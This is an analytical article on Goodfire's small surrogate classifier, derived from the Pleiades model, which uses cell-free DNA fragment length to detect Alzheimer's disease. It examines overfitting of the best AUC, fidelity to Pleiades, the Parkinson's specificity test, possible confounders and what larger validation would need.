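The highest of the six scores, 0.84, is probably somewhat too high, because the model that scores best on these 25 people is likely to have been partly lucky. If all six models were equally good and their errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.10, the best score would exceed the true value by about 0.13 on average. The actual effect is smaller because four of the six models share the length inputs, so their errors are related. The 0.78 for length is less suspect because the analysis of Pleiades had already singled out length.

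The researchers also made choices that don't show up as separate models, such as which seven measures to use, whether to rank the regions, and where to set the 90% threshold. If they made any of these choices after seeing a score on the 25 people, the test was not fully held out. The remedy is to fix the 11 inputs and their weights, then score the surrogate once on people whose results nobody has seen. Ludwig and Mullainathan used sealed data this way in the judges study.

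### Does the surrogate describe Pleiades?

Goodfire appears to have fitted the small model to the diagnoses, using Pleiades only to decide what kind of inputs to try. It calls this distilling Pleiades into a simpler model, though distillation usually means fitting the small model to the large one's outputs. Goodfire reports no measure of agreement between the two models and no score for Pleiades on the same 25 people.

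The scores other accounts give for Pleiades are hard to compare with the surrogate's. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives Pleiades an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.83 and treats the combined surrogate's 0.84 as approaching that score. The trade publication GEN gives an 89% "success rate" for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease together, without defining the term.

Researchers could measure fidelity by correlating the two models' outputs separately for patients and for controls. If the groups were combined, two accurate models would agree partly because both give patients higher scores. With 25 people, the estimates would be very imprecise. Even for the whole group, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.80. But measuring fidelity does not require new diagnoses, so researchers could run the surrogate and Pleiades on hundreds of blood samples from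 people of unknown status, as long as the laboratory prepares and sequences the samples in the same way.

If the surrogate did not follow Pleiades' outputs, it might have found a useful signal other than the one Pleiades uses.

### The test on Parkinson's disease

A test for Alzheimer's disease should not respond to every condition that damages the brain, so Goodfire applied its final classifier, apparently the one with all three kinds of input, to data on Parkinson's disease. The AUC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. An interval this narrow implies at least 115 people, so this result is more precise than any of the scores for Alzheimer's disease.

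Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier may be specific to Alzheimer's disease. The result is encouraging and makes it less likely that the classifier merely detects chronic illness. But it has two other possible explanations. Differences in how laboratories prepared the samples could have stopped the classifier from working on the Parkinson's data at all, in which case it would also have missed Alzheimer's patients there. Or the classifier could rely on a difference in how patients' and controls' data were collected, one that was present in both Alzheimer's groups but not in the Parkinson's data.

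To separate these explanations, a laboratory would need to process samples from Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people together. The classifier should give high scores to the Alzheimer's patients and similarly low scores to the other two groups. If the Alzheimer's patients also scored low, the classifier would have failed to transfer.

Blood DNA probably carries some signal of Parkinson's disease that a classifier could find. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports high accuracy in detecting that disease as well.

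For doctors, a comparison with other forms of dementia would be more important. Alzheimer's disease accounts for 60% to 70% of dementia cases (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*). Most of the rest are vascular, Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia, which can cause similar symptoms. A classifier that distinguishes Alzheimer's patients from healthy people might not distinguish them from patients with these other dementias.

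### Other reasons for a difference in fragment length

Goodfire states that fragment length may track the disease itself or correlate with a confounder. A confounder is plausible because age and other diseases also affect DNA fragments, and old people with dementia often have several illnesses at once. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that the distribution of fragment sizes changes with age and that vascular, neurological and inflammatory diseases alter fragmentation patterns. Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, report fragmentation changes in people with liver disease and a range of other conditions.

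How the blood is handled also matters. *Scaling Pleiades*, a customer story by Prima Mente's computing supplier, Nebius, notes that samples from the same tissue can behave differently depending on how people handle them. For example, if nurses took patients' blood at a memory clinic and controls' blood at a research centre, the two groups' samples might have waited different lengths of time before processing.

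| Possible difference between patients and controls | How it could affect the score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before processing | Blood cells that burst in the tube add longer DNA | Divide fresh samples in two, process the halves after different delays and compare their scores |
| Sequencing batch | Laboratory steps can favour shorter or longer fragments | Put patients and controls in every batch, and sequence some samples in two batches |
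| Age | Fragment sizes change as people get older | Check whether the score rises with age among healthy people, and compare patients with controls of the same age |
| Other illnesses | Vascular, inflammatory and liver disease alter fragments | Score people who have these illnesses but not dementia |
| Medication | Patients may take drugs that controls do not | Score newly diagnosed patients before and after they start treatment |

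Age and sex are unlikely to explain the difference in the training data because the groups were well matched. A quirk of the original study should not help the classifier on OPTIMA unless OPTIMA shares it. But both are Oxford studies of people with memory problems, so they could have similar differences between patients and controls.

Pleiades does not protect against confounders, because its disease classifier was trained on data from the same 81 people as the surrogate. If patients' samples had been processed after a longer delay than controls' samples, both models could have learned to detect that delay.

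An earlier paper, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease*, compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, respectively, a difference that was not significant. This is compatible with Goodfire's result, because the surrogate uses the relative lengths in particular regions and its ranking step removes any overall shift. The supposed signal is therefore a subtle regional pattern that only sequencing can reveal, not a general shortening of DNA in the blood.

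### Limits and later evidence

Goodfire names two main limitations. The data come from few people in a narrow demographic and geographic range, and establishing a biological mechanism would require laboratory experiments.

GEN's news coverage was less careful, saying that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can serve as a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease. Goodfire describes its main contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that analyzing Pleiades helped it choose which of many possible signals to test first. The 0.78 supports this more modest claim better. However, fragment length was already an established signal in cancer, so researchers might have thought of it without Pleiades.

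In the study of 1,446 people, other researchers looked at fragmentation directly and reported that its patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in a group of 645. This result comes from a much larger sample and supports the general idea that such patterns contain information about the disease. But the abstract gives no score, and the study covered much more than fragment length and did not test Goodfire's 11 inputs.

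Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way, and according to the customer story, a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have released those results by December 2026. GEN reports that doctors at 15 sites in the United Kingdom are using Pleiades in a clinical study called SANDBOX, but success there would support Pleiades, not the length surrogate.

Annapragada and colleagues' work on liver disease suggests what a larger validation could look like. They developed their classifier on 423 people, tested it on a separate group of 221, and checked that it responded little to other diseases. With 221 people in equal groups, an AUC of 0.78 would have an interval of about 0.72 to 0.84.

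A DNA test would also have to compete with protein tests that doctors can already use. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared no blood test for the disease before May 2025 and four by September 2026. The most useful validation would therefore measure proteins and DNA fragments in the same people, which could show whether fragment length improves diagnosis for patients whose protein results are already known.
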